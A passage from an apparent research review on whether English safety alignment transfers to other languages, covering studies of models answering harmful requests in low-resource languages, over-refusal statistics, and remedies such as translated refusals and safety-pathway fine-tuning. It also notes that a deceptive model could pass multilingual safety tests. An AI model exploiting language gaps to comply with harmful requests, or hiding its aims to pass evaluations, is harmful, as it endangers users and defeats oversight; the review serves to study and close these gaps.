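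Open-ended questions produced more variation. When asked which qualities children should learn, GPT-4o put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese, which counts against a cultural explanation. Piper warns against such explanations for what is often random variation, and with three answers per question it is hard to tell cultural differences from random ones.

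A more reliable difference appeared when a user planning to protest against new labor laws said that her sister thought it was dangerous. DeepSeek helped her reassure the sister in both languages, but in Chinese it also reliably discouraged her from going. GPT-4o gave advice on protesting even in Chinese, so the language alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek did this.

Piper also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a chat window, reasoned in English and then translated its answer. If other models do the same, this could explain much of the consistency. Users would still benefit from that consistency, but it would be weaker evidence of deep training. A model that first restates a Hindi question in English could give the right answer even if its training had produced only a habit tied to English wording (explanation A). Researchers running such tests should therefore record the language of the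 reasoning as well as the language of the answer.

More recent models also differ in how they respond to a change of language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave models personal dilemmas and measured whether their advice favored the individual or the group. Writing in the user's native language moved Claude's advice further toward the group and Gemini's toward the individual, while GPT-5.4 responded only to the user's stated country. The opposite shifts in Claude and Gemini suggest that a language does not simply bring its speakers' values with it.

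A person's country and language usually go together, so it helps to test them separately. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) varied only the country. The study turned 55 items from the World Values Survey into requests for advice and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, first with no country and then with an opening sentence that placed the user in one of 12 countries. A separate instance of the model then estimated where each answer fell on the survey's scale. A human coder's ratings of 40 answers agreed closely with the model's.

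Naming a country hardly changed the positions. The average shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and no country's shift was statistically significant. Of 545 comparisons between answers to the same question with and without a country named, 138 showed a change, and 83 of those moved toward the views that people in that country hold.

Pourdavood concludes that Claude adapts its rhetorical framing to the user's culture but not its substantive positions. The study's results support the claim about positions better than the claim about framing. How directly Claude gave advice varied widely by topic but little by country. It gave a clear recommendation in 80% of answers about gender and family, but in only 13% of those about moral questions such as abortion. Claude therefore seems to have adapted neither its framing nor its positions much when it was given only a country name. The study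 chose topics on which countries disagree sharply, so Claude may adapt more on less divisive ones.

### A safety instruction in 16 languages

Fukui (2026) argues in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that safety measures can cause the harm they are meant to prevent, as medical treatment sometimes does. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, ran 1,584 simulations, most of them with Llama 3.3 70B. In each, ten copies of a model played residents of a closed facility for 15 turns while an authority figure subjected them to growing sexual pressure, exclusion and enforced silence. Some or all of the copies received an English instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse harmful acts, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure.

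The main outcome was a "collective pathology index":

CPI = z(monologue) + z(sexual) − z(protective)

Each term is based on the share of utterances containing a certain kind of text, and z converts it to standard deviations above or below average. Monologue means private thoughts in parentheses or asterisks, and keyword lists identify sexual and protective content. As the number of agents with the instruction went from none to all ten, the index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. Fukui calls the rise in Japanese "alignment backfire".

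A second study extended this to 16 languages. In the first round of simulations, the index fell in eight languages, most of all in English, Russian and Turkish, and rose in the other eight, most of all in Dutch, Italian and French. Neither cultural individualism nor the amount of training text explained the split. In the main analysis, the fall in the first group was statistically significant but the rise in the second was not. This suggests that the instruction helped in some languages and had little clear effect in others, with weaker evidence for a general reversal.

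It is doubtful that the index measures harm. The split between the two groups of languages came entirely from monologue, since changes in sexual and protective content did not differ significantly between them. Fukui treats monologue as a sign of withdrawal from the group, but an agent also raises the index when it adds an aside about how wrong the situation is. It might also raise the index by naming a sexual act in order to object to it. Languages may also differ in how often their writers put thoughts in parentheses.

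More direct measures suggest that the instruction helped in Japanese, where it increased protective vocabulary by 63%. When the authority figure enforced silence, refusals rose from 52% with no instructed agents to 74% with ten. When the scenario turned to forced intimacy, fully instructed groups refused 74% of the time in Japanese and 37% in English.

Fukui replies that these refusals did little good. About 89% of protective speech in Japanese appealed to group harmony, along the lines of "let's all support each other", and rarely defended a particular person, compared with 41% in English. This could be an important weakness in the Japanese answers, but the share was also 89% without the instruction, so the instruction did not cause it. When Fukui then told agents to address people by name, they used names much more often, but 86% of their protective speech still appealed to harmony.

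The result in Japanese also failed to replicate. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, the index fell slightly in Japanese, but not significantly. It fell in English for both models, but significantly only for GPT-4o-mini. Both models failed a manipulation check, which tests whether an intervention had its intended immediate effect. The instruction should have increased protective vocabulary by at least 20%, but it didn't for either model in either language, and GPT-4o-mini used 26% less of it in Japanese. It is therefore unclear how the instruction affected these models, or whether it affected them much.

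Fukui acknowledges a simpler explanation for the backfire. The instruction was in English even when the agents spoke Japanese, and this mismatch may have caused the problem. No simulation gave Japanese-speaking agents the same instruction in Japanese, and native speakers did not review the translations. The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but the first, which found the backfire, was not. The paper also describes this study as standardizing scores separately within each combination of condition and language, which cannot be correct because every average would then be zero.

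The experiment varied an instruction in the prompt and did not change the models' training, so it provides little evidence about whether English alignment training transfers to other languages. Its more useful finding is that the same instruction can produce different kinds of protective speech in different languages, which counting refusals would not show.

### Adaptation of manner or change of principle

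A model adapts its manner when it expresses the same judgment in a way that suits the language, but it changes its principles when its standards of honesty or care depend on the language a person writes in. The table lists proposed signs that researchers could look for when comparing answers to the same request in two languages.

| What to compare | Adaptation of manner | Change of principle |
|---|---|---|
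| Facts and risks | Both answers contain them, in softer or blunter words | One answer leaves out a serious risk or error |
| Recommendation | It is the same, or differs because of relevant local facts | It differs although the relevant facts are the same |
| Confidence | Both answers give similar odds when the user asks for a number | The odds differ |
| Request for frankness | The answers become more alike | The difference remains |
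| Stated location | The difference follows the user's circumstances | The difference follows the language, even for users in the same place |

DeepSeek's warning about the protest could be sensible for someone in Beijing, where protesting can be dangerous, and most people who write in Chinese live in China. To separate location from language, a researcher could have one user write in Chinese from Toronto and another in English from Beijing. Which user got the warning would show whether the model was responding to the danger in Beijing or to the use of Chinese.

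Good judgment sometimes means giving different advice in different countries. In one of Pourdavood's scenarios, a father asks what to do after his 19-year-old son comes out as gay. A model could recommend supporting the son in every country, but where homosexuality is a crime it should also mention the legal danger. A score for how accepting the advice is would not show whether the model gave that warning. Explanation C predicts that the model's concern for the son will stay the same while its practical advice changes with the facts.

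Researchers also have to distinguish a lack of candor from a lack of ability, much as they distinguish refusal from incomprehension. Suppose they write 100 business plans, each with one serious flaw, and translate them into Hindi. They first ask the model for general feedback and note whether it mentions the flaw. In a separate conversation, they ask for the plan's biggest weakness. The table gives hypothetical results and assumes that any flaw the model volunteers is one it can also find when asked directly.

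| | Finds the flaw when asked | Volunteers the flaw | Share of known flaws volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 90 | 95% |
| Hindi, same candor | 94 | 89 | 95% |
| Hindi, less candor | 94 | 55 | 59% |
| Hindi, less ability | 58 | 55 | 95% |

In the last two rows, the Hindi answers mention the same number of flaws, but for different reasons. Improving the model's Hindi would help in the last row. In the row above it, the model can already find the flaws but doesn't mention them, which is a difference in honesty. Researchers should repeat each request many times, because two answers can differ by chance even in the same language.

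Feedback that mentions a flaw should also make clear how serious it is. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. But a Hindi speaker may recognize polite criticism as serious even if a literal English translation sounds mild. Researchers could test this by asking Hindi and Russian speakers to estimate the plan's chance of success before and after reading the feedback in their own language. If both groups lower their estimates by about the same amount, the softer Hindi wording has conveyed the same judgment. If the Russian speakers' estimates fall sharply while the Hindi speakers' hardly change, the feedback has misled the Hindi speakers, even if it sounds natural to them.

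## Judging what uneven transfer shows

A model that refuses a harmful request in English and answers it in Swahili seems to have learned a habit of English conversation rather than an aversion to harm. Oppong and colleagues conclude from their results in four African languages that multilingual safety alignment is superficial. The reasoning behind such conclusions has two premises:

1. A model with an abstract disposition to avoid harm acts on it wherever it understands a request.
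2. Models understand some requests in other languages and still answer them harmfully.
3. Therefore, what those models learned was not an abstract disposition.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "understand" means the same thing in each. It counts against explanation C (the abstract disposition) but doesn't establish explanation A (a pattern tied to English wording). Under explanation B (a simple rule attached to a shared concept), a model could also understand a Swahili request without the rule taking effect.

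### Whether models understand the requests they answer

Premise 2 needs only one clear case, and Mistral's coherent Swahili answer to a harmful request is probably one. But models sometimes answer harmful requests in English too, so evidence of uneven transfer requires a model that refuses reliably in English and much less reliably in another language, on requests it understands equally well in both.

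Many results don't show that refusals failed to transfer from English to other languages. AfriqueQwen, one of the models Oppong and colleagues tested, often answered harmful requests in English too, so its harmful answers in Twi aren't evidence of failed transfer. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, small models answered the requests they understood in low-resource languages about as harmfully as the English ones.

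Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely their models were to produce any of several standard refusal phrases, in English or the user's language. The average was about 1%, which they take as evidence that the models understood the requests but did not connect them to refusal. But garbled output would also lower this figure, and the figure is hard to interpret without the same estimate for English requests that the models do refuse. The refusal probabilities also fit poorly with their internal measurements, since Hausa had by far the highest probability, at nearly 4%, but showed the weakest transfer of the English refusal direction.

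The RefusEU experiment provides better evidence. After refusal training in English only, the 70B Llama model answered very few harmful questions in German but about a fifth in Slovenian. Nobody checked whether it understood each question, but a model of that size probably understood most of the Slovenian ones. Premise 2 therefore seems true, though for fewer requests than the raw gaps between languages suggest.

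### Understanding comes in degrees

A model can summarize a request without recognizing what makes it harmful, just as someone with school French can follow the story of a joke and miss the point. Comprehension checks mostly test whether the model can identify the topic and goal. Acting on an abstract disposition also requires recognizing who might be hurt and why. The argument fails if "understand" means grasping the full significance in premise 1 but only the gist in premise 2.

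On this view, explanation C predicts that refusal will decline gradually as comprehension worsens. Researchers could test this by including difficult English requests, such as ones written in dense legal or technical prose, and scoring comprehension for every request. If the model refused as often in Swahili as in English that it understood equally well, the language itself would make no difference. If it refused less often in Swahili, comprehension could not explain the remaining gap. The researchers would have to choose the comprehension measure beforehand, since otherwise a defender of C could respond to every failed prediction by demanding a higher standard of understanding.

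### Dispositions that fail to show

Premise 1 also assumes that a disposition always shows itself when the occasion arises. This resembles what philosophers call the simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M whenever C occurred. The philosophy paper *Teleological Dispositions* gives a counterexample. Poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, even though it won't kill someone who takes the antidote. The paper notes that the philosopher Choi denies that such cases refute the analysis.

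*Minkish dispositions* introduces a term for a disposition that a thing has but might not display in response to the relevant stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the stronger general claim that nothing about an object's actual behavior ever seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

A model might have a disposition against harm that Swahili input doesn't trigger. In some languages, researchers restored many refusals by strengthening the English refusal direction. But the same intervention can make models refuse harmless requests, so it may force refusals rather than trigger an existing disposition.

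This reply could also make explanation C impossible to refute, because a defender could call every harmful answer a blocked disposition. With a poison, chemists can identify the antidote and check that the poison kills without it. A defender of C should similarly name the obstacle in advance and show that refusals return once researchers remove it. For example, if the obstacle is weak processing of Swahili, the model should refuse after restating the request in a language it knows well, preferably not English, where a refusal could be mere habit.

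### Whether the shortfall lies in pretraining

A model can't apply a refusal it learned in English to a Swahili request if it doesn't connect the Swahili words with the concept it learned to refuse. Oppong and colleagues point out that developers don't explicitly train models of this size for safety in African languages. The model had learned little Swahili or Amharic in pretraining, so it may have learned as much as it could from the English alignment data.

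Pretraining probably doesn't explain the Slovenian result, though, because the same 70B model refused reliably in Slovenian after training on the much larger set in all 12 languages. Pretraining had given it enough Slovenian to learn to refuse in the language, but training on the smaller English set did not teach it to do so reliably.

A cleaner experiment would pretrain several models on different amounts of Swahili text and then give them identical alignment training in English. If the models pretrained on more Swahili refused more often in Swahili, that would show that at least part of the shortfall comes from pretraining.

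Whatever the cause, a disposition against harm doesn't protect Swahili speakers if it fails to operate in Swahili. The cause still matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem or predict what the next model will do. Improving the model's Swahili should help if poor Swahili was blocking the disposition, but not if the model learned only a habit tied to English wording.

### Moral judgment in a foreign language

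People also judge some moral questions differently in different languages, so the argument can be tested on humans. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) used the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop a train from killing five people is to push a heavy man in front of it. They randomly assigned 317 people to read it in their native language or in one they had learned later. In the native language, 20% chose to push the man, compared with 33% in the foreign language. These figures exclude 41 people who misunderstood the scenario.

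A second experiment, with 725 students, found a larger difference (18% and 44%). It also included the switch dilemma, in which a person can divert the train onto a track where it will kill one man instead of five. About 80% chose to do this in either language. If using a foreign language had made people answer more randomly, the foreign-language figure should have been closer to 50%.

The cultures associated with the languages don't explain the result either, because native Spanish speakers were more willing to push in English and native English speakers were more willing in Spanish. The increase was 32 percentage points among students with below-average proficiency in the foreign language and 20 points among the others. But everyone in a classroom used the same language, so differences between classes could have affected the result.

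Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the same shift in the footbridge dilemma, but emotions were weaker in both dilemmas and did not explain the shift. They propose that a foreign language reduces people's access to social and moral norms. If so, people still hold the norm but are less likely to apply it, much like a disposition that isn't triggered.

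### Later studies and meta-analyses

Later research suggests a smaller and less consistent effect. *Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) combined 91 experiments with 13,886 participants, about four-fifths of them on moral dilemmas and the rest on decisions about risk. The average odds ratio was 1.34, which would raise a rate of 20% to about 25%, whereas the second experiment by Costa and colleagues corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.6.

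Results also varied so much that the expected range for 95% of similar future studies runs from an odds ratio of 0.29 to 6.11, where any value below 1 means an effect in the opposite direction. The paper's table of raw data also has the counts from *Your Morals Depend on Language* in the wrong columns, so most native-language participants appear to push the man. If the average was calculated from these misplaced counts, it slightly understates the effect.

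Meta-analyses that cover only moral judgments find the foreign-language effect mainly in personal dilemmas, where the harm is direct and physical. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, report a difference of 0.32 standard deviations in these dilemmas and no reliable effect in impersonal ones. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, also found the effect in personal dilemmas, but it was weaker in people who rated their foreign-language reading more highly. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of dilemma research, describes the meta-analytic effect as very small even in personal dilemmas.

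Two preregistered studies in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) found that using a foreign language had no effect on people's decisions. The first study had 150 participants and the second had 121, all native English speakers who knew Spanish. In both studies participants took longer to decide in Spanish, and in the first they were also less confident and changed their minds more often. They rated their Spanish fairly highly, so the studies don't rule out an effect in less fluent speakers.

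### What changes in a foreign language

Someone who becomes more willing to push the man may care less about harming him or more about saving the five. To separate these, researchers pair each dilemma with a version where the harm brings too little benefit to justify it. They then calculate

U = p(reject harm | little benefit) − p(reject harm | more lives saved)

D = p(reject harm | more lives saved) / (1 − U)

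where U measures concern for outcomes and D measures reluctance to cause harm whatever the outcome. Suppose a person rejects 90% of the low-benefit harms and 60% of the life-saving ones in their native language. Then U is 0.30 and D is 0.86. If the rates in a foreign language are 80% and 50%, U is still 0.30 but D falls to 0.71. The person now accepts more life-saving harms without caring any more about saving lives.

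*Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (Kirova, Tang and Conway, 2023) found this pattern in 237 Russian speakers. Participants accepted harming someone to save lives in 42% of cases in Russian and 50% in English. Their reluctance to cause harm was about a third of a standard deviation lower in English, while their concern for outcomes barely differed.

Among those who read in English, people who reported better comprehension tended to be both more reluctant to cause harm and more concerned about outcomes. Average comprehension was 9 out of 10, so small differences in understanding may matter even among people who pass a basic check, and the same could be true of models.

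### Whether people's values are shallow

Uneven transfer does not seem enough to show that a model has no abstract disposition against harm, because the same reasoning should then apply to people. The students understood the footbridge dilemma, and many gave a different verdict because of the language. It would be strange to conclude that they had no real objection to killing, since 56% refused to push the man even in the foreign language. The dilemma also sets two serious concerns against each other, so a modest change in the weight of one can reverse the verdict without removing either.

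In *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable*, Dias Costa (2026) argues that a foreign language makes moral reasons harder to express. Saying that five is more than one takes little vocabulary, but explaining why it is wrong to use a person as a means takes much more. Dias Costa proposes scoring the reasons people give as well as their choices. The account is theoretical, but if it is right, people may hold their values more deeply than their answers in a foreign language suggest.

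*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that preference tuning gives models shallow dispositions, similar to the moral heuristics people use when they don't deliberate. Such heuristics work in familiar cases and fail in unusual ones. Some human moral judgment is therefore shallow too, but people can also notice an inconsistency and think again.

The human evidence weakens premise 1, because it suggests that a value can be real and still depend partly on language. It doesn't excuse the larger failures in models, because thoughtful people disagree about the footbridge dilemma, whereas most harmful requests in safety tests have an obvious right response. A closer human comparison would test whether bilingual people are more willing to help a burglar when he asks in their second language. If some were, their objection to burglary would seem rather shallow.

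### A worked update

Bayes' rule can combine the evidence from successful transfer in one language and failure in another. The probabilities are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that exactly one of the three explanations is true and that all three start equally likely. Each explanation's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the likelihood, which is how probable the result would be if that explanation were true.

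Suppose a model trained to refuse in English also refuses reliably in German. This would be unlikely under A (0.10) but very likely under B (0.90) and C (0.95). Now suppose the model answers harmful Swahili requests that it seems to understand. This would be very likely under A (0.9). It would be fairly likely under B (0.5), because the model can understand a request without activating the particular concept the rule is attached to. It would be less likely under C (0.2), because the model has more ways to notice the harm.

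| | A: English pattern | B: simple rule | C: abstract disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of success in German | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Probability after success | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Likelihood of failure in Swahili | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability after both results | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The success in German nearly eliminates A but hardly separates B from C. The failure in Swahili then favors B over C by a factor of 2.5. It makes A only slightly more probable, since A still can't explain the German refusals. Someone who thinks real dispositions often fail to trigger might raise the likelihood of failure under C from 0.2 to 0.4, which would make the final probabilities 0.10 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.41 for C.

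The update also depends on how far researchers can trust the comprehension check. Let c be the probability that the model really understood the Swahili requests. If it didn't, all three explanations predict failure, say with a probability of 0.9. The likelihood of failure under each explanation becomes

c × (likelihood if it understood) + (1 − c) × 0.9

| Probability that the model understood | A | B | C |
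|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

With a perfect check, B is more than twice as likely as C. If the check is no better than chance, B is only slightly more likely, and if the model understood nothing, the failure provides no evidence. A check that raises c from 0.5 to 0.8 can therefore affect the conclusion more than hundreds of extra prompts.

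### What success in every language leaves open

If a model passed the test in every language it understood, that would show that its refusals don't depend on English, but the test would have changed only the language. A translated request for help with a burglary is still a single request with an obvious answer, and the model loses nothing by refusing it.

An agent that has to finish a task may have an incentive to cause harm if a harmless method fails and a harmful one works. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* argues that preference tuning leaves models open to attacks that set helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty against one another. Translating an ordinary harmful request into another language doesn't create such a conflict. The misbehavior that Kutasov and colleagues traced in Claude 4 appeared when the model was using tools on its own, whereas its safety training had covered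 chat.

Long tasks give a model many more chances to go wrong. If it had an independent 1% chance of a serious lapse at each of 200 steps, it would finish without one about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Lapses in real tasks are unlikely to be independent, since an early mistake can affect later steps. Tests of single replies don't measure the lapse rate per step or how errors build up.

Deliberate deception is even harder to detect this way. A capable model that was hiding its aims could recognize a safety test in Korean as easily as in English and refuse in both. An honest model would also refuse in both. Since the two models would pass with nearly the same probability, a pass barely changes the odds that a model is deceptive. Adding languages doesn't help, because a deceptive model that understood them all would pass those tests too.

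## Deciding whether English alignment data is enough

A developer about to release a model in Slovenian needs to know how often it will answer harmful Slovenian requests, how often it will refuse harmless ones, and whether Slovenian training data would help, but not whether the model has an abstract disposition against harm. English alignment data can produce substantial transfer and still leave a model unfit for release, as the larger RefusEU model's results in Slovenian show.

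### Choosing languages and a tolerable gap

The number of harmful answers a model gives in one language is roughly

harmful answers = N × q × h

where N is the number of requests in that language, q is the share of them that are harmful, and h is the harmful compliance rate. Suppose a service receives a million Slovenian requests a month and one in a thousand is harmful. At the RefusEU rate after English-only training (19.80%), the model would give 198 harmful answers a month. At the rate after training on all 12 languages (1.47%), it would give about 15. A developer might tolerate 15 insulting poems but not 15 sets of instructions for a weapon, so the limit has to depend on the type of harm.

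How many people ordinarily use a language is a poor guide to whether it needs testing, because someone with bad intentions can choose any language the model understands. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) makes this point about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks. The Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, suggests full evaluation for high-priority languages, chosen partly by number of speakers and by where malicious actors operate. Other languages would get basic evaluation, and low-resource languages a minimum safety floor. Tests of deliberate misuse would cover more languages, including some with few ordinary users.

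An average across languages can hide a serious failure. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed published harmlessness scores for older models in up to ten languages. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2), but its lowest score was worse (62.6 against 70.1). The open model Vicuna averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. A developer should therefore set a limit for each language. Over-refusal needs its own limit too, since Yoon and colleagues found that safety training reduced helpfulness more in some languages than in others.

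The number of test prompts determines how strict a limit the developer can check. If a model answers none of n independent harmful prompts harmfully, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its harmful compliance rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A model that passes all 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 prompts per language with no failures, and more if there are any.

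### English requests with refusals in other languages

The obvious way to close a gap is to translate the English safety data. *English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes translating only the refusals. Each training example pairs a harmful request in English, preceded by an instruction such as "Please answer in Javanese", with a standard refusal in Javanese. The English request is meant to activate the model's existing safety knowledge, while the example trains it to refuse in Javanese.

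They chose this design after finding that the language of the reply mattered more than the language of the request. When Llama-3-8B received harmful requests in low-resource languages and replied in the same languages, 18.8% of its replies were harmful. The rate was 13.0% for English requests with low-resource replies and 2.9% for low-resource requests with English replies. The model could apparently recognize most of the harmful requests in low-resource languages but was worse at refusing in those languages. However, the comparison left out every request that the model didn't answer in the specified language. If it refused a Javanese request in English when it should have used Javanese, that refusal didn't count, so the first two rates may be too high.

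The team paired each of 50 English requests with ten reply languages to make 500 training examples. They tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, and measured general ability with multiple-choice questions. The table compares their method with three alternatives.

| Training examples | Llama-3-8B: harmful compliance | Llama-3-8B: accuracy outside English | DeepSeek-7B: harmful compliance | DeepSeek-7B: accuracy outside English |
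|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 47.0% | 22.4% | 31.6% |
| Translated requests, translated refusals | 1.05% | 25.2% | 2.16% | 30.0% |
| Translated requests, English refusals | 0.76% | 19.2% | 2.44% | 27.4% |
| English requests, translated refusals | 0.22% | 44.2% | 0.92% | 30.6% |

All three kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful answers, so they differed more in their side effects. Training Llama-3 on translated requests reduced its accuracy outside English to about chance on four-option questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, which is plausible because every example in that training was a refusal. But mixing in ordinary instructions reduced accuracy further, to 10.1%, so over-refusal may not be the whole explanation. DeepSeek's accuracy hardly varied with the kind of training.

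The training replies were apparently in the same ten languages as the test. The model had never trained on a harmful request in Javanese, so the training transferred from English requests to Javanese ones. But it had trained on Javanese refusals, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a language with neither harmful requests nor refusals in the training data. The team also didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, and their safety classifier had no separate category for irrelevant replies. The method can cover more languages with few resources, provided the developer checks that the model hasn't simply learned to refuse.

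### Translating the reasoning as well as the request

Safety examples for reasoning models include a chain of reasoning, which a developer can either translate or leave in English. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili compared the two options during a five-week project for BlueDot, an organization that runs AI safety courses. The project extended STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples in which a model reasons about safety policies before answering. The tested model had 1.5 billion parameters and normally reasons in the user's language. An automated judge scored its answers to harmful requests from StrongREJECT and JBB in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

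| Training examples | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | Safe answers, JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests, translated reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

On average, translating the requests added 14.5 and 7.8 percentage points, while also translating the reasoning added only another 2.1 and 1.0. Al Sahili concludes that translating the reasoning matters, but these averages support a weaker claim. The study used one small model and no repeated runs, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance. The model trained on translated reasoning also often did better in English than the one trained only in English. Al Sahili suggests that seeing the same safety logic in several languages teaches a more general procedure, but the improvement could also come from more training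 examples if each translation added to the total.

Training on English data alone transferred substantially, producing about two-thirds of the total improvement on both tests. But about a third of the English-only model's StrongREJECT answers were still unsafe, as were 17% of the best model's, so none of these models would be fit for release. The models trained on translated data had trained on all five test languages, so their results show the benefit of covering a language rather than transfer to a new one.

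### Training only the shared safety pathways

A test of transfer to a new language has to leave that language out of the training data. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Bridges Safety?*, with a method that changes less than 1% of a model's parameters. For each language, they looked for neurons that contribute strongly to refusing harmful requests but not to answering ordinary ones. They then linked neurons in adjacent layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one strongly affected the other. They call the resulting network a safety pathway, and they call the links that also appear in the English network a shared pathway.

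To check that the shared pathways matter, the team replaced the pathways' activity with its average on harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 52.7% of harmful requests in languages other than English, up from 31.4%. Doing the same to random pathways of equal size had almost no effect. The team then trained models on English refusals and their translations, changing only the parameters in the English pathway.

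Their mathematical analysis shows why English data might be enough for one language but not another. Let g_E and g_L be the gradients of the safety loss in English and in language L, restricted to the shared pathway. For a small training step of size η, the loss in L changes by approximately

−η ( g_L · g_E + α |g_L|² )

where α is the weight given to training data in L. With English data alone, α is zero and only the first term remains. English training then helps L if the two gradients point in similar directions, does nothing if they are perpendicular, and does harm if they point in opposite directions. Data in L adds the second term, which always reduces the loss unless g_L is zero. The formula holds only for small steps and assumes that safety in each language depends mainly on that language's own pathway.

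Whether English alignment data is enough can depend on the model. On MultiJail, English-only training was nearly sufficient for Gemma-2-9B. It reduced the model's average rate of harmful compliance from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding translations reduced it to 2.3%, so English-only training produced more than four-fifths of the improvement. The same training was clearly insufficient for Qwen3-8B, whose rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% with translations.

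The team trained Gemma-2-9B five times, each time leaving one language out of the safety data and then testing the model in that language. The table gives the MultiJail results.

| Language left out | Before training | After training without it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 10.16% | 1.90% | 81% |
| Nepali | 13.65% | 2.86% | 79% |
| Hungarian | 9.21% | 4.44% | 52% |
| Bengali | 13.02% | 7.30% | 44% |
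| Afrikaans | 4.44% | 2.86% | 36% |

Of these remedies, this one provides the best evidence that training in several languages helps in others. But the benefit varied widely, and not in a way that could be predicted from how much text the model had seen in each language. Miao and colleagues suggest that languages with little pretraining text, such as Nepali, may depend more on direct training data, yet without any such data Nepali improved almost as much as Korean. In Afrikaans, the model gave about five fewer harmful replies, which could be chance. The team tested only Gemma, which had already been through Google's own safety training, possibly in these languages.

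The pathway method's choice of parameters may matter less than the data. Ordinary adapters, which also change only about 1% as many parameters as full training, matched it on MultiJail for Gemma and came close for Llama (5.9%, against 5.0% for the pathway method). The pathway method was much better only for Qwen3 (8.3%, against 24.9% for adapters). Qwen3 also refused more harmless requests afterwards, up from 1.6% to 5.6% on XSTest, while over-refusal fell slightly in the other two models. A developer without tools for studying a model's internals could therefore start with ordinary fine-tuning on several languages and would often get most of the benefit.

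### Reward models in low-resource languages

Developers who use reinforcement learning face another obstacle, because a reward model has to recognize good answers in every language it scores. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, reviewed 207 studies of language model safety, only 18 of which meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. They report that reward models picked the better of two answers 63% to 66% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource ones. If a reward model's accuracy is a, its correct choices exceed its wrong ones by

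a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

This is 30% of all comparisons at an accuracy of 65%, and zero at 50%. Reinforcement learning with the second reward model would push the language model in directions unrelated to quality.

The review also suggests that the gap between languages mostly appears during alignment. Before alignment training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 77.4% of requests in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. Afterwards, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, so the drop in low-resource languages was only a little over half as large.

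Lucas and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that alignment after pretraining is "structurally ineffective" in low-resource languages and that developers should build safety into pretraining. They acknowledge that the reward model figures come mainly from one 2024 study and need replication. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO also don't need a separate reward model. Miao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning after pretraining to reduce Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance in Swahili from 37.8% to 5.7% on MultiJail.

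The review's experiment is also more encouraging than its conclusion. The team tested 20 safety classifiers, models that label content as harmful or harmless, on 50 dialects of English. Average accuracy was 82.8% in Standard American English and 67.1% in the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect data reduced the overall gap to at most 0.2 points. In six dialects, the classifiers still missed harmful content more often, by 5.6 to 6.4 points. The team takes this as a sign that fine-tuning cannot fully repair what pretraining left out. They may be right, but fine-tuning still removed most of the gap. The experiment is only indirect evidence about languages such as Hausa, which differ from English far more than any English dialect does.

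A developer should test the reward model in each language before relying on it. Native speakers can rank pairs of answers, and if the reward model agrees with them only about half the time, the developer should use examples or preferences from native speakers instead.

### Harms and knowledge that exist only locally

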